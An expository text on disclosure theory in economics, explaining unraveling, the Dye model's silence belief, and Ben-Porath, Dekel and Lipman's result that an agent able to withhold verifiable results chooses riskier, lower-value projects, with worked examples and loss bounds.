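# How the prospect of disclosing verifiable results distorts decisions

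## Verifiable evidence, silence and the choice of project

Disclosure theory, a branch of economics, studies what people reveal when they can prove what they know but are free to keep quiet. Most of the theory takes the facts as given and deals with which ones people disclose. But the prospect of disclosing results can also change which projects people take on in the first place.

The manager of a drug company chooses which of several compounds to develop, and investors do not see the choice. Some months later, a clinical trial may have produced a result. If so, the manager decides whether to publish it. Until the drug's final success or failure is known, the share price depends on what investors believe. A manager who cares about that price has some reason to favor a compound that could yield a striking trial result, even if another compound would be worth more on average.

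Much of what follows is based on the model in *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018). In the model, an agent chooses a project and may later hold evidence of how it turned out. The agent cares what an observer believes about the outcome. For example, the agent could be a manager and the observer the stock market. The agent could also be an incumbent politician who picks a policy and reports on its progress to voters before an election, or an entrepreneur who may have to sell part of a venture before anyone knows what it is worth. The model adds a choice of project to an older theory of disclosure, which this section explains first.

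### Why silence can fail

Verifiable evidence is proof that the agent can show or withhold but cannot fabricate. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a diamond seller who states a stone's weight, which any third party can check, and guarantees it in writing. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is not verifiable, because nobody can say what would settle it. Grossman's sellers may be vague (the owner of a one-ounce diamond can truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce), but they may not lie. This distinguishes the theory from models of "cheap talk", in which the agent can claim anything with no direct effect on its payoff, and from models in which the agent can misreport but doing so directly lowers its payoff.

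Grossman and, independently, Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions an agent with bad news cannot pass for average by staying silent. This argument is called unraveling, and Jiang (2025) gives a numerical example in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes. A manager wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. The manager knows the firm's value, but buyers know only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose buyers pay the average, 1/2, for a firm whose manager stays silent. Then every manager whose firm is worth more than 1/2 will prove its value. Buyers infer that the remaining firms are worth between 0 and 1/2, so they pay 1/4 for them. Now managers whose firms are worth between 1/4 and 1/2 do better by disclosing. The price for a firm whose manager stays silent drops to 1/8, then to 1/16, and keeps falling until it reaches 0 and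 every manager discloses.

Vagueness unravels in the same way. In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. Buyers take a label promising at least six apples to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven, and they take a missing label to mean that the box is empty. If this is right, a law against lying has the same effect as a law that compels disclosure.

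Milgrom's proof takes a different route, and the idea behind it returns later in this section. His seller can always reveal everything, so whatever report the seller prefers must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who draws correct inferences cannot be too high on average either. An estimate that is never below the truth and equals it on average must equal it every time, so the seller conceals nothing that matters. ("Truth" here means the expected quality given all the seller's data.)

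The result assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the observer knows that the agent has evidence. Milgrom acknowledged that the second assumption is strong, since it means that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making the amount of information that the seller holds random and unverifiable, but did not develop the idea.

### The Dye model and the silence belief

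Four years later Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of his answers was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding information or has none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the mathematics of this explanation.

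In the Dye model, the agent obtains evidence with probability q1, and that evidence proves the outcome x exactly. Otherwise, the agent has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. The observer sees evidence only if the agent shows it. The silence belief, x̂, is the outcome the observer expects when the agent shows no evidence.

The observer's belief is x if the agent shows proof of x, and x̂ if the agent withholds it. An agent who wants the belief to be high therefore shows x when it is above x̂ and hides it when it is below. When x equals x̂, the agent is indifferent, and the usual convention is to disclose. The disclosure threshold therefore equals the silence belief.

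That number has to be consistent with the rule it produces. Silence has two sources. With probability 1 − q1 the agent has no evidence, and the outcome is then on average the ordinary mean of the project, μ. With probability q1 the agent has evidence but keeps quiet if the outcome falls below x̂. Since x̂ is the average outcome over all these silent cases, the amounts by which they exceed x̂ must cancel the amounts by which they fall short:

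(1 − q1)(μ − x̂) = q1 · E[max(x̂ − x, 0)]

The left side is the upward pull of agents who truly have nothing to disclose. On the right, E denotes an expected value, and the term in brackets is the amount by which the outcome falls below x̂, or zero if it does not. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, point out that this expected shortfall is the value of a put option, a contract that pays its holder if a price ends below an agreed level.

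For q1 strictly between 0 and 1, the equation has exactly one solution, because as x̂ rises from the lowest possible outcome to μ, the left side falls steadily to zero while the right side rises from zero. When nothing is disclosed, the observer therefore expects an outcome below the mean but above the worst possible one. In Jiang's phrase, investors grant silence some "benefit of doubt", and managers with bad news benefit from this by staying silent.

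How much an agent can hide depends on q1. For the firm in the unraveling example, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall is x̂²/2. Solving the equation gives a silence belief of about 0.41 at q1 = 1/2, 0.24 at q1 = 0.9 and 0.09 at q1 = 0.99, so even an agent who almost certainly has evidence can hide the worst eleventh of outcomes. Disclosure becomes full only in the limit as q1 approaches 1. The same logic suggests that firms should release more bad news as an earnings announcement approaches, because investors become surer that the manager knows the figures.

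Gietzmann and Ostaszewski note that, of all the cutoffs an agent might use, the equilibrium cutoff x̂ produces the lowest possible silence belief, even though hiding each outcome below it makes sense once the agent has the evidence. Hiding an outcome below the current average of the silent cases lowers that average, and hiding one above the average raises it. An agent who hides exactly the outcomes below x̂ therefore hides every outcome that lowers the average and none that raises it.

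Uncertainty about evidence is one of two classic ways to stop unraveling. The other is a cost of disclosure, such as giving useful information to a competitor. The agent then discloses only if the outcome exceeds what observers expect when the agent is silent by more than that cost. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine both in one theory in which the agent privately knows a random cost of disclosure. The Dye model is the special case where that cost is either zero or infinite.

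Which friction is realistic depends on the setting. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, considers the Dye model a reasonable fit for pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms, whose trials produce verifiable results at times outsiders cannot predict. He is more doubtful that it fits earnings guidance, because it is hard to see how a firm could lack useful information about its own earnings. Managers also publish bad news fairly often, which is hard to explain with the basic model. Bertomeu and colleagues find many negative surprises in their sample of management forecasts and take them as evidence that costs vary from firm to firm.

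### An example with two outcomes

Suppose the project is fixed and pays 0 or 6 with equal odds, so its mean payoff is 3. The agent obtains evidence with probability q1 = 1/2. The four combinations of payoff (0 or 6) and evidence (obtained or not) are equally likely.

| Evidence? | Outcome | Probability | What the observer sees | Observer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1/4 | Proof of 6 | 6 |
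| Yes | 0 | 1/4 | Nothing | 2 |
| No | 6 | 1/4 | Nothing | 2 |
| No | 0 | 1/4 | Nothing | 2 |

If the agent shows a 6 and hides a 0, silence covers three of the four cases, with outcomes 0, 6 and 0, which average 2. Since 2 lies between 0 and 6, the agent does want to show the 6 and hide the 0.

No other disclosure pattern is an equilibrium. If the observer expected the agent to disclose both results, silence would mean only that the agent had found no evidence, and the silence belief would be 3. An agent with proof of a 0 would then stay silent. If the observer expected the agent to hide both results, the silence belief would again be 3, and an agent with proof of a 6 would disclose it.

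The table also shows that what the agent gains by concealing failures, it loses when it has a success it cannot prove. In the two cases where the outcome is 0, the observer estimates it at 2, which is too high by 2. In the one case where the outcome is 6 and the agent cannot prove it, the observer also estimates it at 2, which is too low by 4. The errors cancel across the three cases.

### Adding the choice of project

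Ben-Porath and colleagues put one more stage in front of all this. The game now runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses a project from a finite set. Each project is a list of possible outcomes, none below zero, with their probabilities. The observer knows which projects are available but does not see which one the agent takes.
2. With probability q1 the agent obtains proof of the outcome, and shows it or withholds it. The chance of getting proof does not depend on the project or on how well it went.
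3. The observer forms a belief b, equal to the expected outcome given whatever the agent has shown. If the agent has shown proof of x, then b = x. If not, b = x̂.

Afterwards the true outcome x comes to light, and the agent's payoff is

αx + (1 − α)b

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the true outcome. (The full model also has a challenger who may hold evidence and wants b to be low; leave that player out for now.) At α = 1 the agent cares only about the real result, and at α = 0 only about appearances.

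For a company, the payoff is a mixture of the long-run share price, which reflects true profits, and the short-run price, which reflects the market's belief about them. In an interpretation offered by Ben-Porath and colleagues, a typical shareholder may need cash and have to sell early, with probability 1 − α. That shareholder gets b on an early sale and x otherwise, so a manager who serves the shareholder faithfully will maximize this same payoff. Distortion can therefore arise even when the manager's interests don't conflict with the owners'.

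The yardstick for distortion is the first best: the project with the highest expected outcome, or the payoff from choosing it. The agent would choose this project if it had no control over disclosure. To see why, suppose the observer learns the outcome with some fixed probability q, whatever the agent does and whether the news is good or bad. The agent's expected payoff from a project with mean μ is then

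αμ + (1 − α)[qμ + (1 − q)x̂]

The observer does not see the choice, so the agent cannot move x̂ by choosing differently and does best by making μ as large as possible. (If α and q are both zero, nothing the agent does affects its payoff, so every project is equally good for it.) A rule that forces the agent to publish every result it obtains would also lead it to maximize μ. Unraveling would do the same, because with q1 = 1 the agent can hide nothing and picks the best project. The distortion therefore arises only if the agent sometimes has evidence and sometimes does not.

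### Why correct beliefs average out to the truth

In equilibrium, the agent's project must be the best choice given x̂, and x̂ must be the right estimate given the project the agent actually chooses and the results it hides. If the agent picks at random among several projects, the estimate must also account for the odds of each.

The second condition puts a firm limit on what the agent can gain. Probability theory has a rule, the law of iterated expectations, by which the average of correct conditional estimates equals the overall average of the thing estimated. Applied here, it means that the observer's belief, averaged over every case in which the agent speaks or keeps silent, equals the true mean of the chosen project:

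μ = (1 − q1)x̂ + q1 · E[max(x, x̂)]

With no evidence the belief is x̂, and with evidence it is the larger of x and x̂, because the agent hides any x below x̂. In the example the right side is 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 4 = 3, the project's mean. Milgrom's proof uses the same averaging step. There the agent can always reveal everything, so the estimate can never be too low and must be exact every time. In the Dye model an agent with a success may lack the proof, so individual errors remain but average to zero.

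In equilibrium, the true outcome x and the belief b both average μ, the expected value of the agent's project. The agent's expected payoff, the average of αx + (1 − α)b, is therefore also μ for any α. The agent can do no better than the first best, and it does worse whenever it chooses a project with a lower mean.

But the equality holds only for the choice the observer expects. In the example, the observer expects the 0-or-6 project and reads silence as 2. An agent who secretly took a project that always yields 0 would hide every result, and the observer would still believe 2. Even an agent who cares only about belief would not make this switch, since it lowers the observer's average belief from 3 to 2, but it shows that a hidden change of project can leave that average above the truth. If some other switch benefits the agent, the agent will make it, and an observer who understands the agent's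 incentives will expect it and adjust x̂ to match. The agent then bears the full loss from the worse project, despite having chosen it only to look better.

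## Why an agent who can hide failures chooses riskier projects

Ben-Porath and colleagues show how control over disclosure changes an agent's choice between two projects. Project G yields 4 for certain. Project F, like the project in the earlier example, yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, so its mean is 3. The agent cares only about the observer's belief (α = 0) and gets proof of the outcome with probability q1, strictly between 0 and 1.

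G is the first best, so an agent with no control over disclosure would choose it. Suppose an auditor publishes the outcome with probability q, whether it is good or bad, and the observer expects the agent to choose G. If nothing is published, the observer expects an outcome of 4, and secretly switching to F would lower the agent's expected payoff from 4 to 4 − q.

### Why the agent does not choose the safe project

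Now let the agent decide what to disclose, and suppose again that the observer expects G. The silence belief is still 4, because an agent with a certain 4 has nothing to hide and can only be silent for lack of proof. But an agent who secretly takes F can now show a 6 and hide a 0. Its expected payoff is

(1 − q1) · 4 + q1 · (½ · 4 + ½ · 6) = 4 + q1

This is more than 4, so the agent will switch. A failure doesn't lower the observer's belief, because the observer assumes that a silent agent got a 4 but had no proof of it, while a success raises the belief to 6. An observer who expects G would therefore be wrong, so G is not an equilibrium.

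If the observer expects F, the equation for the silence belief gives x̂ = 6(1 − q1)/(2 − q1), which is close to 3 when evidence is rare and falls towards 0 as evidence becomes certain. Whether the agent would switch to G depends only on the cases where evidence turns up, because without evidence the belief is x̂ for either project. With evidence, G yields a belief of 4, while F yields 6 half the time and x̂ the other half, or 3 + x̂/2 on average. F is therefore at least as good for the agent as G exactly when x̂ is at least 2. This holds when q1 is at most 1/2, so F is an equilibrium up to that point.

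Choosing F is also the only equilibrium when q1 is at most 1/2. The silence belief falls as the observer thinks F more probable, because F has the lower mean and only F produces failures to hide. It is therefore lowest when the observer is sure of F. If q1 is below 1/2, even this lowest value exceeds 2, so the agent prefers F whatever the observer expects. If q1 is exactly 1/2, the silence belief equals 2 when the observer is sure of F and exceeds 2 otherwise, so choosing F is still the only equilibrium.

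The agent ends up with an expected payoff of 3, a quarter less than G would have given it. This happens however small q1 is. With α = 0, the choice of project affects the agent's payoff only when evidence turns up, so one chance in a thousand of holding proof is enough to settle the choice. (An agent who also cares about the true outcome needs a better chance of proof before it gives up G, as a calculation below shows.)

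### Mixing when evidence is likely

When q1 is above 1/2, the agent can't choose either project with certainty in equilibrium. If the observer were certain that the agent had chosen F, the observer's belief after silence would be below 2, and the agent would prefer G. If the observer were certain of G, that belief would be 4, and the agent would prefer F. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the agent therefore picks at random between the two.

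The odds follow from the fact that an agent will randomize only if it is indifferent, which requires a silence belief of exactly 2. Let p be the probability that the agent takes F. There are two ways for the observer to see nothing:

- The agent has no evidence. This has probability 1 − q1, and the outcome is then 4 − p on average.
- The agent took F, obtained evidence and found a 0. This has probability q1 · p/2.

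The silence belief is the average outcome over these cases, so

x̂ = (1 − q1)(4 − p) / (1 − q1 + q1 · p/2) = 2

which gives p = 2 − 2q1. The agent's expected payoff equals the average mean of the projects it takes, 4 − p, or 2 + 2q1.

| Probability of evidence (q1) | Silence belief | Probability of choosing F | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.84 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.57 | 1 | 3 |
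| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

As evidence becomes more likely, silence becomes more suspicious, so a smaller risk of F is enough to hold the belief after silence down to 2. In a market with many such firms, one can read p as the share of managers who gamble.

### The option value of silence

The same reasoning applies to any set of projects and any α. Given a silence belief x̂, an agent who takes a project with mean μ expects

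αμ + (1 − α)[(1 − q1)x̂ + q1 · E[max(x, x̂)]]

The function max(x, x̂) is flat until the outcome x reaches x̂ and then rises one for one. Because this makes it convex, spreading outcomes out around the same mean can raise its average but never lower it. If x̂ is 2, for instance, an agent with proof of a certain 2 gets a belief of 2, while an agent with evidence on a project that pays 0 or 4 with equal odds gets 3 on average. The agent therefore acts as if it liked risk, although it has no taste for risk as such.

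It helps to split the maximum into the outcome itself plus whatever the agent gains by hiding it: max(x, x̂) = x + max(x̂ − x, 0). The expected payoff then becomes

[α + (1 − α)q1] · μ + (1 − α)q1 · E[max(x̂ − x, 0)] + (1 − α)(1 − q1)x̂

The last term is the same for every project because the observer does not see which one the agent chooses. The agent therefore cares only about a project's mean and the expected shortfall of its outcome below x̂. That shortfall is the option value of silence, which is what an agent with evidence expects to gain from being able to hide an outcome worse than the silence belief. It is also the put option in the equation for x̂.

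*Value creation with Dye's disclosure option* treated a manager's disclosure rule as the exercise of an option before the theory of project choice. Ben-Porath and colleagues say that many accounting papers had noted the convexity in Dye's model but, to their knowledge, none had identified its implications for risk-taking.

In the example, F has an option value of x̂/2 and G has none, as long as x̂ is at most 4. When the observer expects G, x̂ is 4, so the option is worth 2 to an agent with evidence, while the difference in means is only 1. Concern for the true outcome weakens the incentive to choose F. At x̂ = 4, the agent prefers F only if (1 − α)q1 > α. An agent with α = 0.1 therefore chooses G unless its chance of evidence exceeds 1/9, and an agent with α of 1/2 or more always chooses G.

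Guttman and Meng (2021), in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, work out the option value for outcomes that are equally likely anywhere in a range. If the silence belief lies inside the range, the option value is

(x̂ − lowest outcome)² / (2 · width of the range)

If the silence belief is 80 and projects have a mean of 100, a project that ranges from 80 to 120 has an option value of zero, because it never produces anything worth hiding. The option value rises to 4.5 for a range of 50 to 150 and to 16 for a range of 0 to 200, because a riskier project has more outcomes below the silence belief, and they lie further below it.

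### The general result

In Theorem 1, Ben-Porath and colleagues derive a prediction about equilibrium from this preference. The theorem's definition of risk uses a project's expected shortfall below a level z, E[max(z − x, 0)], where x is the project's outcome. One project is riskier than another if the two have the same mean and the first has an expected shortfall at least as large at every z. It is *strongly riskier* if its expected shortfall is strictly larger at every z between the lowest and highest possible outcomes.

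For example, a project M that pays 0, 3 or 6 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has the same mean as F, 3. F's expected shortfall below z is z/2, while M's is z/4 for z up to 3. M's then rises faster, but does not reach F's until z = 6. So F is strongly riskier than M.

The theorem applies to an agent without a challenger when α is below 1, q1 is strictly between 0 and 1, and all available projects have the same lowest and highest possible outcomes. If some project R is strongly riskier than a project S, the agent never chooses S in any equilibrium, even when randomizing among projects.

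The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the agent sometimes chose S. At that equilibrium's silence belief x̂, S would have to give the agent at least as high a payoff as R. Write out both payoffs with the formula above. The terms in μ cancel because the means are equal, and the terms in x̂ alone cancel because the observer's belief does not depend on the hidden choice. What remains is

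(1 − α)q1 · (S's expected shortfall below x̂) ≥ (1 − α)q1 · (R's expected shortfall below x̂)

Since (1 − α)q1 is positive, we can divide by it, so S's expected shortfall at x̂ must be at least as large as R's. But R is strongly riskier, so its expected shortfall is larger at any level strictly between the lowest and highest outcomes. Both can hold only if x̂ is at one end of that range.

The agent never chooses S, because the silence belief lies strictly between the lowest and highest outcomes. It is below the highest outcome because it never exceeds the mean of the project the agent chooses, and that mean is below the highest outcome. If the silence belief equaled the lowest outcome, the agent would gain nothing by hiding any result, so the observer would learn from silence only that evidence was missing. The silence belief would then have to equal the mean, which is above the lowest outcome,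 a contradiction.

The argument depends on each condition. If α were 1, the agent would not care about beliefs. If q1 were 0, it could never prove a success. If q1 were 1, unraveling would push the silence belief down to the lowest outcome, and the option to hide would be worthless. The common range keeps x̂ at a level where the two projects differ. Without it, x̂ might lie below every possible outcome of R and S, and an agent with evidence would then disclose all of them.

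The word "strongly" matters as well, because extra risk appeals to the agent only if it increases the expected shortfall below the silence belief. A variant of F that pays 0 half the time, 5 a quarter of the time and 7 a quarter of the time is riskier than F and has the same mean. But if these are the only two projects, the silence belief is at most 3, and the variant adds spread only among outcomes above that, which the agent would show anyway. The option value is x̂/2 for both projects, so the agent is indifferent between them and would prefer F if it were improved even slightly.

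Ben-Porath and colleagues add that the theorem holds in the Dye model and also when a disclosure cost prevents unraveling, provided the cost is small enough.

### Accepting a lower mean

Preferring the riskier of two projects with equal means does no harm by itself, since both have the same expected value. The harm arises because the preference is strict, so the agent still prefers the riskier project, R, when its mean is slightly lower.

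The payoff formula gives the rate of exchange. For a given x̂, the agent will give up an amount d of expected outcome to gain an amount v of option value if

[α + (1 − α)q1] · d < (1 − α)q1 · v

An agent with α = 0 will give up as much as one unit of expected outcome for each unit of option value. When α and q1 are both 1/2, it will give up at most a third of a unit.

These sacrifices can be large. Suppose the agent chooses between M, which has a mean of 3, and a worse version of F that pays 6 less than half the time. With α = 0 and q1 = 1/2, choosing the worse F is the only equilibrium as long as its chance of success is above about 41%. At that threshold its mean is about 2.47, so the agent gives up more than a sixth of M's mean.

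In an extreme case, α is 0 and one project pays a fixed amount for certain. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the agent can be relied on to choose that project only if no other project has any chance of paying more. For example, the agent might choose between G, which pays 4 for certain, and a long shot that pays 5 one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing. If the observer were sure the agent had chosen G, the agent would switch to the long shot. It would almost certainly fail, but it could stay silent and the observer would still believe the outcome was 4. Occasionally it would succeed and could show a 5.

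The equilibrium loss is still not enormous, because always choosing the long shot is not an equilibrium either. An observer who expected the long shot would infer from silence that the project was worth almost nothing, and the agent would return to G. With q1 = 1/2, the agent takes the long shot only about once in 8,000 times, but even that small probability lowers the silence belief enough to make the long shot no better than G. The largest losses occur when the worse project is itself an equilibrium choice, as F is, and even then an agent in this setting keeps at least half of the first best if q1 is above zero.

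These examples assume that the riskier project has a lower mean. Guttman and Meng give a reason why it might. In their model, the manager picks a project and may then learn how productive it is before deciding how much to invest in it. A manager who doesn't learn this has to guess how much to invest, and loses more cash flow on average by guessing when the possible productivities are further apart. Suppose average productivity is 100. By their formulas, an informed manager can invest the right amount and expects a cash flow of 100 from any project. An uninformed manager expects about 97.8 if productivity ranges from 50 to 150, and about 88.9 if it ranges from 0 to 200. The riskier project is therefore worth less on average, unless the manager is sure to be informed.

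The manager would not take the riskier project if disclosure were complete. If disclosure is voluntary, the choice depends on how much the manager cares about the share price, which Guttman and Meng measure with a weight equal to 1 − α. A manager who cares only about the price always takes the riskier project, and one who cares only about cash flow always takes the safer one. Between these extremes, the probability of taking the riskier project rises or stays the same as the weight on the price increases. Such comparisons are straightforward because their model always has exactly one equilibrium. Ben-Porath and colleagues allow for a much wider range of projects and cannot rule out several equilibria for the same set of projects.

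### Who bears the cost

In the first example, the agent gets 3 but could have had 4. The observer's estimates are right on average, so stock market investors who buy shares at prices based on those estimates lose nothing on average. The manager, or the shareholders the manager represents, bears the loss. Observers who are affected by the outcome, as voters are by a policy, also lose.

The agent would like to promise to choose G, but the observer cannot check the promise. If the observer believed it, the agent would gain q1 by breaking it. The agent would choose G if the observer could see the project. Otherwise, the agent would do better to give up control over disclosure before choosing a project, for example by arranging for all results to go to the auditor described at the start of this section. This would raise the agent's expected payoff from 3 to 4 when q1 is at most 1/2, and from 3.5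 to 4 when q1 is 0.75. The arrangement has to be binding, because an agent who later finds a 0 will want to withhold it.

The agent shows only genuine proof, and the observer knows that silence may conceal a failure, so it would be misleading to call this deception. Ben-Porath and colleagues compare the distortion to older models of short-termism, in which managers shift future cash flow into the present to impress the market. Those managers also cannot fool the market in equilibrium and end up hurting themselves. But they can influence what the market learns only through their business decisions, while in the disclosure model the damage comes from combining a hidden business decision with the freedom to withhold its result.

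The distortion also differs from that caused by a contract that rewards risk directly, such as one that pays a large bonus for exceptional results and has no penalty for poor ones. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, study an agent who can freely add risk to its output without changing the average. The employer deters this with a contract that makes the agent's utility concave in output, so that added risk never helps the agent. If the agent is neutral towards risk and cannot be made to pay for losses, a linear contract is best for the employer. In the disclosure model, the agent's payoff is already linear in both the true outcome and the observer's belief. The convexity that rewards risk comes from the agent's choice between showing the outcome and staying silent. Removing every bonus for exceptional results from a manager's pay could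 therefore leave this incentive in place, as long as the manager cared about the share price before the results were known.

### Choosing a test instead of a project

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who cannot change what an asset is worth but secretly chooses a test of its quality, and can then show or hide the result. Any test may fail to produce a result. Choosing a test corresponds to choosing among projects with equal means, because no test changes the asset's expected value. A more informative test spreads out the possible estimates of that value, much as a riskier project spreads out its outcomes. DeMarzo and colleagues find that the seller picks the test with the lowest silence belief, meaning the belief that buyers would hold after silence if they knew which test the seller had used. If buyers expected a test with a higher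 silence belief, the seller could secretly switch to the one with the lowest and still get the higher price when silent. The same rule selects F over M, whose silence beliefs at q1 = 1/2 are 2 and 2.4. The rule fails when means differ. At q1 = 0.75, F on its own would have a silence belief of 1.2 against 4 for G, yet the agent chooses G half the time. With equal means, the hidden choice wastes nothing unless some tests cost more than others, in which case the seller may pay for a more expensive test that does not raise the average price.

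*How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) shows how a third party can profit from a seller's ability to hide bad results. In its example, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and the seller can pay for a test that buyers don't observe unless the seller discloses the score. If buyers expected no test, they would pay 1/2. But a seller who secretly bought a perfectly accurate test could disclose a score of 1 half the time and sell for 1, and otherwise stay silent and sell for 1/2, for an average of 3/4. The seller would therefore buy the test at any fee below 1/4, and buyers who understood this would no longer pay 1/2 for an asset without a score. If they expect every seller to test, they pay nothing for one. The seller is then "trapped by market expectations" and pays for the test every time, though the average price is still 1/2.

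## How large the loss can be

When the agent takes the gamble F, which pays 0 or 6, over the certain 4 of project G, it loses a quarter of the first best. Other sets of projects can cost it more. In Theorem 2, Ben-Porath and colleagues work out the worst case for any weight on the true outcome, α, and any access to evidence, q1. They allow for every finite set of projects whose outcomes cannot fall below zero, and for every equilibrium, including those in which the agent randomizes. The agent's expected payoff is always at least a share R of the first best, where

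R = [α + (1 − α)q1] / [α + (1 − α)q1(2 − q1)]

The formula holds unless α and q1 are both zero. The guarantee can't be higher, because for some sets of projects the agent's payoff is arbitrarily close to this share.

R is the minimum share the agent is guaranteed to keep, and the actual loss is often smaller than this minimum implies. For example, when α = 0 and q1 = 1/2, R is 2/3, but the agent who chooses F over G keeps 3/4. When α and q1 are both 1/2, R is about 86%, but the agent chooses G and loses nothing.

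The theorem also assumes that the agent has no challenger and that every project is equally likely to produce proof. If α is 0, dropping either assumption can remove the guarantee altogether.

### Why the agent keeps at least half

The proof is short when α is 0, q1 is above 0 and the agent picks a single project with certainty. Let x be the outcome of that project and μ its mean. Let x* and μ* be the outcome and mean of the first-best project. The agent's expected payoff in equilibrium is μ, so we need to show that μ is at least half of μ*.

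1. The agent does not want to switch to the first-best project. Without evidence the observer believes x̂ whichever project the agent took, so only the cases with evidence matter. In those cases the chosen project must do at least as well: E[max(x, x̂)] ≥ E[max(x*, x̂)].
2. The right side is at least μ*, because the larger of x* and x̂ is never less than x*.
3. The left side is at most μ + x̂. Neither x nor x̂ is negative, so the larger of the two cannot exceed their sum.
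4. The silence belief x̂ is at most μ, because silence is never good news.

Together, these steps give

2μ ≥ μ + x̂ ≥ E[max(x, x̂)] ≥ E[max(x*, x̂)] ≥ μ*

Hiding a result can raise the observer's belief by at most x̂, which happens when the result is 0. Since x̂ cannot exceed the mean of the project the agent is expected to choose, the agent never gives up more than that mean to be able to hide failures.

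Step 4 is too generous to the agent, because an agent who often has failures to hide also makes silence more suspicious. The exact formula takes this into account. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove it in an appendix, but there is a shorter route through the equation for the silence belief. Let S be the option value of silence for the chosen project, meaning the expected shortfall of its outcome below x̂. The equation is then

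(1 − q1)(μ − x̂) = q1 · S

Since outcomes are never negative, S is at most x̂. Replacing x̂ with S on the left therefore cannot make that side smaller, so (1 − q1)(μ − S) ≥ q1 · S, which simplifies to S ≤ (1 − q1)μ.

An agent who prefers its project to the first best must gain at least as much from hiding failures as it loses from the lower mean. By the payoff formula in the previous section, this means that

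[α + (1 − α)q1] · (μ* − μ) ≤ (1 − α)q1 · S

Replacing S with its upper limit gives the largest possible loss as a fraction of what the agent ends up with:

(μ* − μ)/μ ≤ (1 − α)q1(1 − q1) / [α + (1 − α)q1]

Solving for μ/μ* gives R. The same steps work for an agent who randomizes, if μ and S are averages over the projects the agent takes.

### A choice that costs almost half

Suppose a long shot pays 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing, so its mean payoff is 1. The only other project pays a fixed amount. The agent cares only about the observer's belief and obtains evidence with probability 1/100.

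If the observer expects the long shot, the silence belief is just over 0.99, close to the mean of 1, because evidence is rare and a silent agent probably has nothing to hide. An agent with evidence about the long shot has a 1% chance of showing 100 and a 99% chance of hiding a 0 and being valued at 0.99, so the observer's valuation averages about 1.98. The agent will therefore turn down a certain 1.98 for the long shot, which is worth 1 on average and so yields only 50.5% of the first best.

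In the general version of this example, Ben-Porath and colleagues let the long shot pay 1/p with probability p. The agent takes it over any fixed amount up to

(2 − q1 − p) / (1 − q1 · p)

This approaches 2 as p and q1 approach zero. When both are 1/2, it is 4/3, the ratio of the means of G and F.

The loss approaches half only if the gamble nearly always fails and the agent cares almost nothing about the true outcome. If the gamble in this example succeeds half the time, the agent keeps at least two thirds of the first best. With q1 at 1/100, raising α from 0 to 1/100 lifts the guaranteed share from about 50% to 67%.

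### Why intermediate access is the most harmful

If α is above zero, the agent chooses the first best when it never has evidence and when it always does. An agent that never has evidence cannot influence the observer, so only the true outcome can guide its choice. An agent that always has evidence cannot hide anything, because of unraveling. The loss arises between these two extremes, which is why the formula for the largest loss contains the factor q1(1 − q1), which is zero at both.

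The table shows how much expected outcome the agent would give up for the same long shot, which pays 100 one time in a hundred. It covers three levels of access, with α = 0.25 and an observer who expects the agent to take the long shot.

| Access to evidence (q1) | Option value of silence | Sacrifice per unit of option value | Largest sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1/3 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
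| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

The sacrifice is largest in the middle row, where the agent accepts a project worth 1 when it could have had a certain 1.33, and so keeps about 75% of the first best. When evidence is rare, a failure is well worth hiding, but the agent seldom gets the chance to show a success, so it will not give up much for the gamble. When evidence is common, the agent would give up more for each unit of option value, but silence is so suspicious that hiding a failure gains it little.

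No set of projects can do noticeably worse than this at α = 0.25. In general, the most harmful level of access is

q1 = √α / (1 + √α)

and the guaranteed share at that level is (1 + √α)/2. For α = 0.25, √α is 0.5, so the minimum is 0.75, at q1 = 1/3. For α = 0.04, the minimum is 60%, at q1 = 1/6. For α = 0.64, it is 90%, at q1 = 4/9. The most harmful level is always below one half.

Better access to evidence can make the worst case worse. At α = 0.25, the guaranteed share falls from 83% when q1 is 0.1 to 75% when q1 is 1/3, then rises to 93% when q1 is 0.9.

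Unlike an agent with α > 0, an agent with α = 0 has no concern for the true outcome to restrain it when evidence is rare. Its guaranteed share is 1/(2 − q1), which always rises with access and is close to one half when q1 is tiny. At q1 = 0 the guarantee disappears, because nothing the agent does affects its payoff, so even the worst project can be an equilibrium choice.

### Outcomes below zero

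The proof that the agent keeps at least half relies on outcomes never being negative. If the lowest possible outcome is some other number L, Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the guarantee becomes

payoff ≥ R · (first best) + (1 − R) · L

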